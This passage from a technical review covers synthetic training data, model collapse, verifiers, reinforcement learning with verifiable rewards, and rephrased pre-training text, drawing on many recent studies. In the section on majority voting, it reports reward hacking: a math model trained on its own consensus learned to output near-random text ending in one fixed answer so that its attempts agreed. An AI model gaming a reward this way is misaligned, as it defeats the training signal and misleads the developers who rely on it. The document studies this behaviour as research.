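The arithmetic assumes that the next model copies its training set, mistakes included. A model that can average out scattered mistakes may do better. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study a simple classifier that learns from labels another model has supplied. In their theory, with unlimited data, the classifier becomes as accurate as possible if the labelling model's error rate is below

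a / (a + b)

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if the error rate is above it. This is the condition that correct labels outnumber wrong ones among those the verifier accepts. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the labelling model could be wrong almost 90 per cent of the time. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that this theory treats errors as random noise on the labels, whereas the errors of a real generator follow patterns.

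Feng and colleagues tested the idea on transformers that learn to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. They trained a generator on 200,000 solved examples and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1 per cent of the true one. When the generator took the most likely token at each step, its answer was correct 20.2 per cent of the time. When it produced 50 candidates by beam search, at least one of them was correct for 60.4 per cent of the matrices. But the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was correct only 19.2 per cent of the time, so the generator's own probabilities were a poor guide to which candidate was correct.

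The team then trained new transformers from scratch on the generator's answers. Without a filter, even 10 million examples, 50 times the generator's own training set, produced a model worse than the generator. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The team also tried verifiers that accepted every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the generator when that share was about 54 per cent. The generator was wrong about 80 per cent of the time, so the theory predicts a threshold of 25 per cent. Feng and colleagues call this a close match, which seems generous. By the formula above, only about a third of the accepted answers were correct at 54 per cent. Many of the others were probably near misses, which a model can still learn from, since two-thirds of the generator's answers were within 2 per cent of the truth.

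Their other experiment used news articles with summaries by professional writers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of the roughly 307,000 training examples and had it summarize all the articles. The team then selected summaries in three ways and trained new models on them.

- A perfect verifier kept the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. The best eighth produced a better model than all the human summaries together.
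- A fine-tuned Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than the generator, kept those it found most probable. The results were about as good as with random selection.
- The generator kept the summaries that it found most probable itself, and the new model was better than the generator.

The result with the perfect verifier is less surprising than it sounds, because that verifier used the human summary of every article. Information from those summaries therefore reached the new model through the selection. The team also used word overlap both to select the summaries and to score the final models. The success of self-selection need not contradict the information objection. Feng and colleagues explain that the model chose from many articles it had not been trained on, which were new real data. They suggest that it also favoured easy-to-learn examples. Llama 3's failure shows that a model that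 writes better is not necessarily better at judging another model's text.

### Where an imperfect verifier leads

Verifiers are rarely perfect, and their mistakes are usually biased in some direction. Yi and colleagues study this in a linear regression where the verifier has its own estimate of the correct weights and rejects any example too far from what that estimate predicts. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

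A simple example shows why early gains can mislead. Suppose the true value is 0, the model starts at 1, the verifier's estimate is −0.3, and each round halves the distance between the model and that estimate. The model moves to 0.35 and then to 0.03, which is almost correct. But the next two rounds take it to −0.14 and −0.22, and it eventually settles at −0.3. That is still much closer to the true value than where it started, but a developer would have done better to stop after the second round. If the verifier's estimate had been 0.3 instead, the model would have improved until it settled there.

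Yi and colleagues found roughly this pattern in a generator of handwritten digits. They trained the generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the best model reached a Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) of 21.2, not far from the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, image quality plateaued early or declined, and without a verifier it degraded severely. The strong verifier had been trained on far more real images than the generator, so the experiment shows that yes-or-no verdicts can transfer knowledge from one model to another, not that a model can improve by itself. The verifier also rejected the harder digits more often, which limited variety.

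The team also ran 15 rounds with a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, on news summaries. When a perfect verifier selected the best eighth of the summaries, the score rose and then levelled off. Without selection, the score fluctuated around its starting value, so the model did not collapse even without the verifier. As in the experiment of Feng and colleagues, the verifier used the human summaries.

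In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (December 2025) train a small network to select data so that each round moves the estimate a certain proportion of the way back towards the truth. They say that this prevents collapse even if the number of samples stays constant, whereas Xu and colleagues had shown that unfiltered chains need a growing number. But their proof assumes that the random error added in each round shrinks to zero, which they justify by letting the number of samples grow, however slowly. With a constant number of samples, the filter would keep the error bounded but would not remove it. If each round halved the inherited error, for example, the expected squared error would settle at 4/3 of what a single round adds.

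The larger difficulty is that the filter depends on already knowing the right answer. Han and colleagues simulated normal distributions and labelled the 70 per cent of points closest to the true mean as good, but a developer who knew the true mean would not need the filter. The labels also treated the tails as bad data, and the simulation updated only the mean, so it could not have revealed a loss of spread. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on a good reference value and on knowing the type of distribution. They did not test a language model, and theory in this area remains far from describing one. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), one of the newest papers, still works with linear regression.

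### Checks that were too weak

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) found in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* that, under every kind of review the team tried, code models retrained on their own programs ended up performing worse than when they started. This happened even though code should suit this approach well, because it can be checked automatically by running it. In each round, the model wrote a pool of programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the team fine-tuned the model on those. The main experiments used SantaCoder, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and the team used three other model families as a check.

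Some filters were independent of the model, such as checks that a program compiles and meets simple quality rules. These kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. Song and colleagues call them "human-style" review, although no person reviewed the programs. A program can also compile and still do the wrong thing. Suppose all correct programs compile and so do 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Keeping only the programs that compile then multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only 1.25, and the ordinary losses of retraining can easily outweigh that gain. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about strong checks, such as thorough unit tests.

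Other filters relied on the model's own judgement. When the model accepted or rejected its own programs, its acceptance scores rose while its results on programming tests fell. Song and colleagues call this a rubber stamp. In the arithmetic, a and b both approach one, so the filter accepts nearly everything.

A self-check can also become too strict. Li and colleagues mention, without giving figures, a judge model that had to infer from a conversation what a good answer would be. They trained it repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts, and it became stricter each time until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers it judged stayed the same. They attribute the drift to the lack of a fixed standard outside the judge that could correct it.

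### From filtering to reinforcement learning

Mathematics allows a stronger check, because many problems have a known final answer. Eric Zelikman and colleagues used known answers in a 2022 method called STaR. A model writes out its reasoning for a set of questions, and the researchers keep the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tune the model on it, and repeat the process.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the failures as well. For each question the model makes several attempts, and a program gives each attempt a reward of one if the answer is correct and zero if not. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to

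weight = reward − average reward for that question

If four of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct attempts get a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The updated model then makes new attempts. If all 16 attempts are wrong or all 16 are right, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in 2025 with its model R1 and a variant, R1-Zero, which went from pre-training to reinforcement learning without training on worked examples in between. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), a program gave R1 one reward for a correct final answer and another for the required format. Nobody scored the reasoning that led to the answer, but the model still developed habits such as checking its own work.

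The model trains repeatedly on its own text, but at every step a program checks that text against an answer key, which is real data. The loop therefore has a check on errors that Chinese whispers lacks.

However, the answer key covers only the final answer. A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the reward will reinforce both. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that such rewards alone do not ensure that the written reasoning supports the answer or plays an important part in producing it. So b is well above zero for the quality of the reasoning, even when the key has no mistakes.

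### Tasks that a model sets itself

People still write the questions in these experiments, whereas in self-play the model writes the questions as well as answering them. *LongZero* (2026) describes two of the best-known systems. In Absolute Zero, one model proposes tasks and learns from solving them, while a computer runs code to check the results. R-Zero trains two models together, a challenger that sets problems and a solver that works on them, with no such outside check.

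If the argument about outside information is right, this difference should matter, and some evidence suggests it does. According to *Tool-R0* (2026), R-Zero gains little and gets worse after several rounds, while Absolute Zero improves at coding and mathematics but remains limited to tasks that code can check. *Tool-R0* presents a rival system, so its assessment of the other two isn't neutral.

More recent systems that generate their own tasks have performed almost as well in some settings as those trained on human-written tasks. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) reports on a 30-billion-parameter agent that practises in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps. The agent tries things out in the apps and then builds tasks from what happened, so the environment confirms that each task is possible and what the result should be. It completed 59.7 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 62.7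 per cent for an agent trained on the full set of human-written tasks. Training on human-written tasks also did better in the other settings, by a wider margin.

Self-play does not solve the problem of the mayor's name. *SE-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can learn the documentation of an unfamiliar programming interface and later use it from memory. The self-play method Absolute Zero scored zero. When the researchers switched to ordinary supervised training on similar self-made tasks, the score rose to 22.5 per cent. They conclude that reinforcement learning was the obstacle and that the self-made tasks were good enough. But the model was given the documentation when it wrote those tasks, so the new facts came from a real document.

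### When the majority is wrong

When no answer key exists, a model's most common answer across many attempts can stand in for the correct one. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every attempt that matched the most common answer. Accuracy on held-out competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. On two of the three training sets, the peak was about as high as when training used the real answer key.

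On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, whereas it kept improving when the model was trained with the answer key. The same breakdown occurred on one of the easier sets after longer training. The model had learned to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question, so all 32 attempts agreed and earned the maximum reward. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

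A small example shows why voting helps at first. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of solving each of six questions and a 10 per cent chance of solving each of four harder ones, on which its most common answer is wrong. Overall, it is right 40 per cent of the time. Voting reinforces the most common answer to each question, so accuracy climbs towards 60 per cent and stops there, and the model no longer solves the four harder questions. In the terms used earlier, the vote is a perfect verifier for the six questions and accepts only errors on the four. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that rewarding agreement with the majority drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to one, whether or not it is correct.

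Training on majority answers should therefore do more harm on harder questions, and later studies support this. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the majority answer is wrong much more often on difficult problems, and it proposes checking answers with an outside tool before the vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2025 AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition. Almost none of the model's majority answers were correct, yet agreement among its attempts rose to nearly 100 per cent while its accuracy fell to zero.

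A model that is learning the right answers also gives more consistent answers, so rising agreement alone is not a sign of trouble. But *From the Inside Out* (2026) shows that in a model trained on the 2024 AIME problems, agreement grew significantly faster with voted answers than with the true ones. To guard against a breakdown, Shafayat and colleagues recommend regularly testing the model on a few problems with known answers and stopping training when its accuracy peaks, which again requires a small amount of real data.

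### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even with a correct answer key, reinforcement learning tends to reduce the variety of a model's output. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) summarizes earlier work on "entropy collapse", in which a model becomes overconfident early in training and stops exploring alternatives. This is part of a dispute over whether such training teaches a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

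Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They gave the models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

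An invented case with two problems shows how both can be true.

| | Solves problem A | Solves problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model much better for a user who asks once, but the model lost a solution it used to find occasionally, a loss that resembles early model collapse.

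With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. They also found that the original models already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning. They conclude that current methods stay within the limits of the original model, whereas distillation from a stronger model can extend them.

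Other research also indicates that models have much of the skill before reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as open, but cites evidence that original models can already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. It also cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that starting the answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovers much of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

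The replies to Yue and colleagues mostly accept their measurements but dispute how general they are. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the limit arises because a model gets no signal from problems it never solves, and that a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks, can supply the missing structure. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on simple sub-tasks it can already sometimes solve lets it build long chains of reasoning that it could not produce before. It cites experiments with artificial puzzles in which pass@k rose substantially after training.

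Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so 128 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on single steps raises the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the model will solve the whole problem 36 per cent of the time. By the measure of Yue and colleagues, the model has then gained a new ability, although training has only made each step more reliable.

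So the two sides are closer than they seem. A verifier can reinforce only what the model already does occasionally, but the model can combine steps it has learned to do reliably into something it never did before. This requires someone to supply tasks easy enough for the model to succeed at sometimes. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they say that longer training and interaction with an environment might go beyond the limits they found.

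## Tests of synthetic text in pre-training

Pre-training text is mostly ordinary prose, which a computer can't check the way it can check a sum or run a program. Researchers therefore test whether generated prose helps or harms a model by training the same model several times and changing only the text.

### One third rephrased

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) made this comparison at Meta in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models from scratch, ranging from 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of text. The real text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the team did not filter it for quality.

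A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral wrote two kinds of synthetic text, rephrased and textbook-style. For the rephrased text, the model rewrote a web page as either a Wikipedia-style article or a list of questions and answers. For the textbook-style text, it turned a page into an outline for a ten-chapter book, then wrote each chapter with only the outline in its prompt. Kang and colleagues measured each trained model's average loss on 14 collections of English text, including patents, court opinions, novels and film subtitles, and on a set of Wikipedia articles.

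Rephrased text helped only when mixed with web text. At the larger data budgets, models trained on a mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Raising the share to two thirds made little difference. Models trained only on rephrased text did no better than those trained on web text, and the team projects that they would do worse at larger sizes.

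Textbook-style text was less useful. Training on it alone led to notably higher loss than training on web text, and a mixture with two thirds textbook-style text also did worse. A mixture with one third overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but that lead seemed to shrink as the models grew.

The team trained about 400 of the models to find the best share of synthetic text. For rephrased text, it was near 30 per cent, though this figure is rough because the team tested no share between 20 and 50 per cent. For textbooks, it was often below 5 per cent in small runs and rose with scale. A high synthetic share also worked less well with larger models than with longer training runs, so the same ratio may not suit a model a hundred times the size.

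Developers will probably see a smaller gain than 5 to 10 times. The comparison was with unfiltered web pages, and Kang and colleagues liken the Wikipedia-style rewriting to aggressive filtering, so a developer who had already removed the worst pages would gain less. The figure also does not include the compute needed to generate the text.

### What the page contributes

One of the team's samples shows how rephrasing works. The source is a shop page for a Porsche 911 intercooler, a part that cools the air going into the engine. The page repeats its title three times and lists every model year from 1978 to 1989. The rewritten article drops this clutter and keeps the facts, such as 35 per cent more cooling area than rival products and a two-week wait for the black finish. These facts were in the source page, so the Mistral model did not need to have learned them beforehand.

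The question-and-answer version is sloppier. It gives the standard part's cooling area as "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". It also replaces a remark that the cooler bolts into the standard position with a question about where to install the bolts. So rephrasing can introduce errors even when the source page is in the prompt.

For one textbook, the model started from a page about the spring training of the Baltimore Orioles, a baseball team. The outline includes a chapter on injured players, but the part that Kang and colleagues print names none of them. It also wrongly lists the Gulf Coast League as one of the team's training fields. The model no longer had the page when it wrote the injury chapter, so any details missing from the outline had to come from its memory or be made up.

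In the earlier village mayor example, a rephrased page could therefore pass on a name that the generator had never seen in training, while a textbook chapter usually could not.

Kang and colleagues conclude that their textbook results show the patterns that theories of model collapse predict, but the match is loose. Dohmatob and colleagues predict that error cannot fall below a certain level, so the harm should become more visible as data grows. The textbook mixtures instead did worst with little data, and the one-third mixture overtook web text as the data grew. A simpler explanation may be that textbooks lack most of the kinds of writing in the test, from court opinions to film dialogue, and that enough web text makes up for this.

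The rephrasing results are harder to square with the theory. Kang and colleagues fitted all their runs to a scaling law,

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Every mixture with synthetic text had a lower estimated E than web text alone. The theorem in *Strong Model Collapse* implies the opposite.

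These estimates are unreliable, since they also give textbook-style text alone a lower floor than web text, although it did notably worse in the actual runs. But the measured speed-up doesn't depend on them. The theorem probably doesn't apply here because it measures harm relative to real data that follow the same rule as the test data. Raw web pages are a much poorer guide to patents and novels, so a cleaned-up page can be more useful than another raw one.

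Raw web pages contained the widest range of words, and their word frequencies were the closest to those of the test collections, so the gain did not come from a better match in vocabulary. The synthetic text covered slightly fewer rare words, but models trained with it had a lower average loss.

Kang and colleagues say that they did not investigate effects over several generations, and none of their models wrote the training text for a successor. Their work shows that a large amount of generated text need not harm the next model, but not whether the tenth model in such a chain would still benefit.

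### Starting from better pages

Other teams have tested whether rephrasing still helps when the web text is already good. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) describes BeyondWeb, a method that rewrites selected web pages in many formats and styles. DatologyAI, where they developed the method, sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the outcome.

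The largest models in the BeyondWeb tests had 8 billion parameters and trained on 180 billion tokens. Training on a mixture of 40 per cent BeyondWeb text and 60 per cent web text from RedPajama, a lightly cleaned collection, gave an average score of 63.7 per cent on 14 benchmarks. RedPajama alone gave 56.6 per cent, which the mixture reached after only 23.2 billion tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, gained 6.7 points.

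BeyondWeb rewrites pages from the higher-quality part of another web collection, so some of its lead in this comparison may be due to the choice of pages rather than the rewriting. Smaller experiments, with 1-billion-parameter models and 20 billion training tokens, separate the two effects.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of good web text, used twice | 45.5% |
| The same web text once, plus rephrased versions of the same pages | 49.2% |
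| The same web text once, plus rephrased versions of poorer pages | 48.6% |
| The same web text once, plus BeyondWeb text | 50.4% |

Rephrasing the pages added 3.7 points over repeating them, without any new real pages. Rephrased versions of good pages also did better than rephrased versions of poorer pages whose originals the model had not trained on.

In another test, the team had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model continue real paragraphs instead of rephrasing them. Adding these continuations gave a score of 46.2 per cent, which was 0.7 points higher than repeating the real text and the same as adding an equal amount of fresh real text. In the TinyStories experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, by contrast, repeating real stories had worked much better than adding generated ones. That generator had been trained on the same stories and had no further knowledge to add. The Llama model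 had been trained on far more than the 20 billion tokens in this test, and Maini and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed knowledge from that training.

In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) focused on the kind of garbling in the Porsche example. They used reinforcement learning to train the rephraser itself. A rewritten page earned a reward if a separate rating model judged it better than the original, and further rewards if it kept the meaning and layout and grew by no more than a quarter in length. By their measurements, 95 per cent of a page's key points survived the rewriting.

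They then trained models of 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters on equal amounts of selected web text and rephrased text. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect, the smallest model scored 0.217, compared with 0.190 when trained on the selected web text alone, a relative gain of 14.5 per cent. The largest model gained 3.7 per cent, or 4.7 per cent with longer training. Doubling the real text instead did not help the two smaller models, because the extra pages were ones the quality filter would normally reject.

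When Yu and Xiong removed the rewards for faithfulness and kept only the one for quality, about four-fifths of the gain disappeared in the smallest model, so rewriting can make a text more polished but less useful.

Yu and Xiong also tested WRAP, the earlier method from which Kang and colleagues adapted their prompts, using the same Mistral model to rephrase the text. WRAP lowered the largest model's score from 0.354 to 0.340, although almost the same kind of rewriting had sped up training when mixed with unfiltered pages instead of selected ones. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the share of rephrased text was higher here, at half, and the test used a set of benchmarks instead of average loss. But they suggest that the benefit depends heavily on what the rephrased text replaces.

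Uniform rewriting may be part of the problem. In Maini and colleagues' long training runs, the advantage of turning every page into questions and answers soon levelled off, while that of BeyondWeb's mixed styles kept growing. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a study led by the AI company Hugging Face that generated over a trillion tokens, however, found that structured formats such as tables, mathematics problems, FAQs and tutorials all gave better results than curated web text. Results also depended substantially on which real text was mixed with them.

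### How large the rephraser must be

Evidence on the size of the rephrasing model suggests that rephrased text does not help mainly by passing on a stronger model's knowledge. If it did, rephrasing would be a form of distillation, and developers of the strongest models could expect little from it because they have no stronger teacher.

Kang and colleagues compared Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters as rephrasers. The 8-billion model produced better training text than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion model brought no further gain and did worse at Wikipedia-style articles. Maini and colleagues found that the score rose from 47.3 per cent with a 1-billion-parameter rephraser to 48.8 with 3 billion and 49.2 with 8 billion. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports no benefit from rephrasers larger than 1 billion parameters.

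The studies disagree about the model size at which the gains stop, perhaps because they used different prompts and source pages, but they all put it far below the size of a leading model. A rephraser's general ability did not predict the results either. Maini and colleagues tried four rephrasers from different families, and the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training text.

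Yu and Xiong's 1-billion-parameter rephraser improved a model almost three times its size and outperformed a method that prompts a 70-billion-parameter model. A rephraser this small can still add something from its own pre-training, but it is unlikely to be the main source of facts. However, all the models trained on rephrased text in these comparisons had at most 8 billion parameters, so the tests do not show how much a leading model would gain.

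### From textbooks to a fully synthetic corpus

Textbook-style generation had its best-known success before most of these tests. In 2023, Microsoft trained Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, mostly on synthetic textbooks, and it matched the scores of much larger models. *It's All Training* (2026) notes that later Phi models brought back curated web text. Kang and colleagues write that Phi-4's developers argue that synthetic text particularly improves reasoning, but acknowledge weak factual grounding and a higher risk of false statements. One would expect these weaknesses when a model writes chapters largely from memory.

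Cosmopedia, an open collection in the style of the Phi data, did moderately well in tests by Maini and colleagues. As 40 per cent of the training text, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's benchmark score from 56.6 to 58.6 per cent. This is a better result than textbooks achieved on average loss, perhaps because benchmarks resemble exam questions. The gain levelled off during training, which the team attributes to the uniform style. But the run drew 72 billion tokens from a collection of about 27 billion, so repetition may also have contributed. In a smaller test, short summaries of web pages scored 46.7 per cent, almost as high as Cosmopedia's 47.1 per cent.

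The French company PleIAs went further and trained models on generated text only. *It's All Training* describes the training set, SYNTH, which contains almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. PleIAs produced it in roughly these steps.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, wrote examples of questions, reasoning and answers.
2. PleIAs used the examples to fine-tune smaller models, one to write questions and another to write reasoned answers.
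3. The question model expanded each passage about a hundredfold, with set variations in difficulty, style and type of reader.
4. The answer model replied with the passage and a related one in its prompt.

In a fifth of these cases, the intended response was a refusal, a correction or a hedge, to keep models from learning that every question has a confident answer. SYNTH also covers arithmetic, creative writing, editing and multiple-choice questions. It falls between rephrasing and textbook-style generation because the form is new but most of the factual content comes from a real article.

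To isolate the effect of the data, PleIAs trained three 600-million-parameter models with the same design and number of training steps. The two trained on real text could not produce valid multiple-choice answers, so the team trained them further on conversations and exam questions.

| Training text | Multiple choice, 22 tests | Open-ended, 8 tests |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, about 17 passes | 26.1% | 10.2% |
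| Educational PDF documents from the web | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |

The multiple-choice lead is less informative than the open-ended results. With four options, guessing gives 25 per cent, so the models trained on real text scored close to chance, while SYNTH is full of questions and answers. The open-ended results suggest that a small model can use facts better when it is trained on them in many forms than when it is trained on the same articles 17 times. Reasoning traces explain little of this benefit, since a model trained without them still scored 22.0 per cent.

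Each figure comes from a single training run, and the comparison counts only the computation for training. The SYNTH model took 843 hours of processor time to train, and its share of the time spent generating the text was another 1,536 hours. The Wikipedia model needed about 945 hours in all.

The SYNTH models also came fairly close to Qwen3-0.6B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trailed it by 4.7 points on multiple choice and 0.7 points on the open-ended tests. Qwen3-0.6B was trained on about 36 trillion tokens and the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model on 158 billion, although the SYNTH count excludes the training data of Gemini and the other generators.

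The SYNTH models were weakest on the broad knowledge that web text supplies, and lagged well behind on benchmarks that test it, such as one on geography. PleIAs asked its largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, about 600 subjects from Wikipedia articles outside the source set. The model declined to answer 67 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for subjects inside the set. When it did answer, 62 per cent of its checkable claims were correct, compared with 82 per cent for subjects inside the set. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token, declined 7 per cent of the time, and 81 per cent of its claims were correct.

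Declining to answer is better than inventing an answer, but the model still lacks the knowledge. PleIAs deliberately cut off the tail of the distribution by choosing some 58,000 articles, much like the generator in *A Tale of Tails* that produces only the most common items. Rewriting the same articles more times would not bring the other subjects back.

SYNTH shows that a useful small model can learn entirely from generated text, but it does not refute the theory of model collapse. The generators had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, people wrote the source articles, and the process ran for only one round. A test of the theory would have the SYNTH models write the next training set, preferably without the articles, and repeat this several times.

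The table lists the main comparisons. "Web" means the real text that each team used as its baseline.

| Kind of text | Real source | Synthetic share | Result | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased pages (Kang and colleagues) | Unfiltered web pages | 33% | Same loss as web 5 to 10 times faster at larger budgets | 1 |
| Rephrased pages (Kang and colleagues) | Unfiltered web pages | 100% | No better than web | 1 |
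| Textbook chapters (Kang and colleagues) | Only an outline based on a page | 33% | Better than web after about 20 billion tokens | 1 |
| Textbook chapters (Kang and colleagues) | Only an outline based on a page | 67% or 100% | Worse than web | 1 |
| Pages rephrased in many styles (Maini and colleagues) | Selected web pages | 40% | 63.7%, web 56.6% | 1 |
| Cosmopedia textbooks (Maini and colleagues) | Only prompts based on web text | 40% | 58.6%, web 56.6% | 1 |
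| Faithfully rephrased pages (Yu and Xiong) | Web pages, with a quality filter on the output | 50% | Score 3.7 to 14.5% higher than selected web text | 1 |
| SYNTH (*It's All Training*) | 58,698 Wikipedia articles | 100% | Open-ended tests 24.3%, real text 10.2 to 13.5%; weak outside its articles | 1 |

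## What developers of leading models do with generated data

Most of the models in those tests were small, and each test covered only one round of generated text. For larger models, the evidence has to come from the developers. Several companies publish downloadable models with technical reports that describe the training data, sometimes in detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models get the highest scores on most benchmarks, disclose much less.

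### Trillions of generated tokens

The American company Arcee trained its model Trinity Large on data that DatologyAI prepared. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of these came from web pages rephrased with methods that extend BeyondWeb, 1 trillion were multilingual text and 0.8 trillion were code. The larger of two training mixtures contained 20 trillion tokens. If that mixture included all the generated text once, it would be about 40 per cent synthetic, as in the BeyondWeb tests.

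The chip company NVIDIA also trains and releases language models, under the name Nemotron. It previously rephrased only the best pages from Common Crawl. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes extending this to pages of the next quality level, from 110 crawls between 2013 and 2025. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, rephrased the pages using five different prompts, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. NVIDIA filters its web data with programs that rate quality. After training had begun, the team found that these programs had given high scores to some uninformative translated pages, such as advertisements and everyday conversations.

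NVIDIA trained the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. Its report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), puts filtered web pages and synthetic versions of such pages together at about 49 per cent of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38 per cent of the last 5 trillion. The real and rewritten pages combined come to roughly 9 trillion tokens, and the training set also contains other synthetic text. For one of these other sets, NVIDIA extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and had a Qwen model turn each one into a question, with the original context in the prompt. Adding the questions to the last 100 billion training tokens of a smaller Nemotron model raised its score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 40 to 50 per cent.

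NVIDIA also uses generated text for languages with little text on the web. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes translating English documents into twelve Indian languages, with an automatic quality check on each translation and human review of a sample. Synthetic and natural text in Indian languages together made up a tenth of a further training run of 100 billion tokens. Such translations can teach a model the language, but their facts and topics still come from the English documents.

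The Chinese company Moonshot AI had a language model rewrite training texts in different styles and from different perspectives to help its model Kimi K2 remember facts. Its report, *Kimi K2* (2025), explains that a model doesn't learn enough from training on a text once, while repeating it many times brings diminishing returns. Moonshot split long documents into pieces, rewrote them one after another and compared the meaning of the result with the source. The team tested the method on an early version of K2, again with SimpleQA.

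| Training on encyclopedia text | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text, ten passes | 23.8% |
| One rephrased version, ten passes | 27.4% |
| Ten rephrased versions, one pass each | 28.9% |

Moonshot rephrased each of its large collections at most twice, although ten versions worked best. The report lists maintaining factual accuracy and limiting invented content and unintended toxicity as unsolved problems with further scaling.

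The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) notes that when Alibaba rewrote web pages as Wikipedia-style articles, the rewriting sometimes added references or web addresses that did not exist. Alibaba also had a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, write several question-and-answer pairs based on each page, and allowed it to decline if the page was poor.

DeepSeek filters some generated text out of its training data and deliberately adds other generated text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes filters that remove mass-produced and templated pages from web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. During mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and fine-tuning, DeepSeek adds records of software agents at work. The two policies are consistent because DeepSeek can choose and check the material it adds. Its description of the corpus, which has more than 32 trillion tokens, gives no figure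 for generated text.

### Data that pass from one developer to another

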